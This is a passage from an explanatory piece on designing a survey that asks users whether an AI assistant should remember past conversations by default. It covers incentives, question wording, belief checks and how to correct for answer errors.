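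The rule gives people little reason to think about their answers. In an evenly divided survey of this size, one answer has about a 2.5% chance of deciding the result. If the right default is worth $2 to the nurse, her expected benefit is 5 cents, less than the 13 cents that forty seconds of her time is worth. If 60% of users want memory, her answer has practically no chance of changing the result. The developer should therefore keep the survey very short.

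A majority rule also doesn't account for how strongly people feel, but asking about that would encourage them to exaggerate. A switch that is easy to find is a better way to protect the minority.

Next comes the statement of use:

> We are asking 1,000 users whether the assistant should remember past conversations by default. If more of them choose "on" than "off," it will do so from March 1. If not, it won't. You can change the setting for your own account at any time. We will publish the result and our decision by February 15.

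The statement gives people a definite outcome to influence and a date on which to check whether the developer kept its word, but they may still not believe it. Far more Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts (43%) than AI companies, so the developer could have a university count and publish the answers.

The question should describe a benefit and a drawback in concrete terms:

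> If memory is on, the assistant can use what you told it in earlier conversations. For example, it could remember your allergies when it suggests dinner. It could also mention a private matter while someone else is looking at your screen. Which default would you rather have for yourself?
>
> - On, unless I turn it off
> - Off, unless I turn it on
> - No preference

Huang and colleagues think their participants might have benefited from examples of how a model behaves. Examples spare people from imagining the feature, but they also influence the answer. The developer should test several pairs of examples in a small trial, and swap the order of the first two options for half of the users. Users who have a view have no reason to choose "no preference", since abstaining can't help their side.

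The belief check comes after the vote, with one question for each doubt:

- How likely is it that we will follow the result of this survey?
- If you turned memory off, how likely is it that the assistant would stop using your earlier conversations?

The second question matters because a user who likes the idea of memory might still vote against it if she doesn't trust the switch. Her vote is honest, and the developer should respond by fixing the switch or explaining it better.

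These answers help interpret the result but shouldn't change it. Suppose 600 people believe the developer and 60% of them choose "on," while 40% of the 400 doubters do. Overall support is 52%, and dropping the doubters would raise it to 60%. But some doubters probably voted "off" because they don't want a company they distrust to keep their conversations.

Finally, the developer asks 300 randomly chosen people the main question again a few questions later, with the options in reverse order. It should decide in advance that only the first answer counts. If 13% of those who chose "on" or "off" switch sides, the usual calculation implies that about 7% of answers are wrong, and correcting for this raises a measured 54% for "on" to about 55%. As long as errors are equally likely in both directions, they can't reverse the result. Repeating the question doesn't catch consistent mistakes or lies.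 It also doesn't measure the preferences of users who ignored the invitation, who may use the assistant less and care less about its memory.

The developer can also compare the survey with users' actual choices, a check that most surveys lack. It could show another 1,000 existing users a screen that requires them to turn memory on or off for their own accounts before continuing. Each user's choice is certain to determine her own setting, so choosing correctly is worth the full $2 to her instead of 5 cents. Some will still click whatever gets them to their conversation fastest. But if 57% choose "on" there and 55% do in the survey, the developer has good reason to trust the survey. If the two results are far apart, it could show everyone the screen instead of setting a default.
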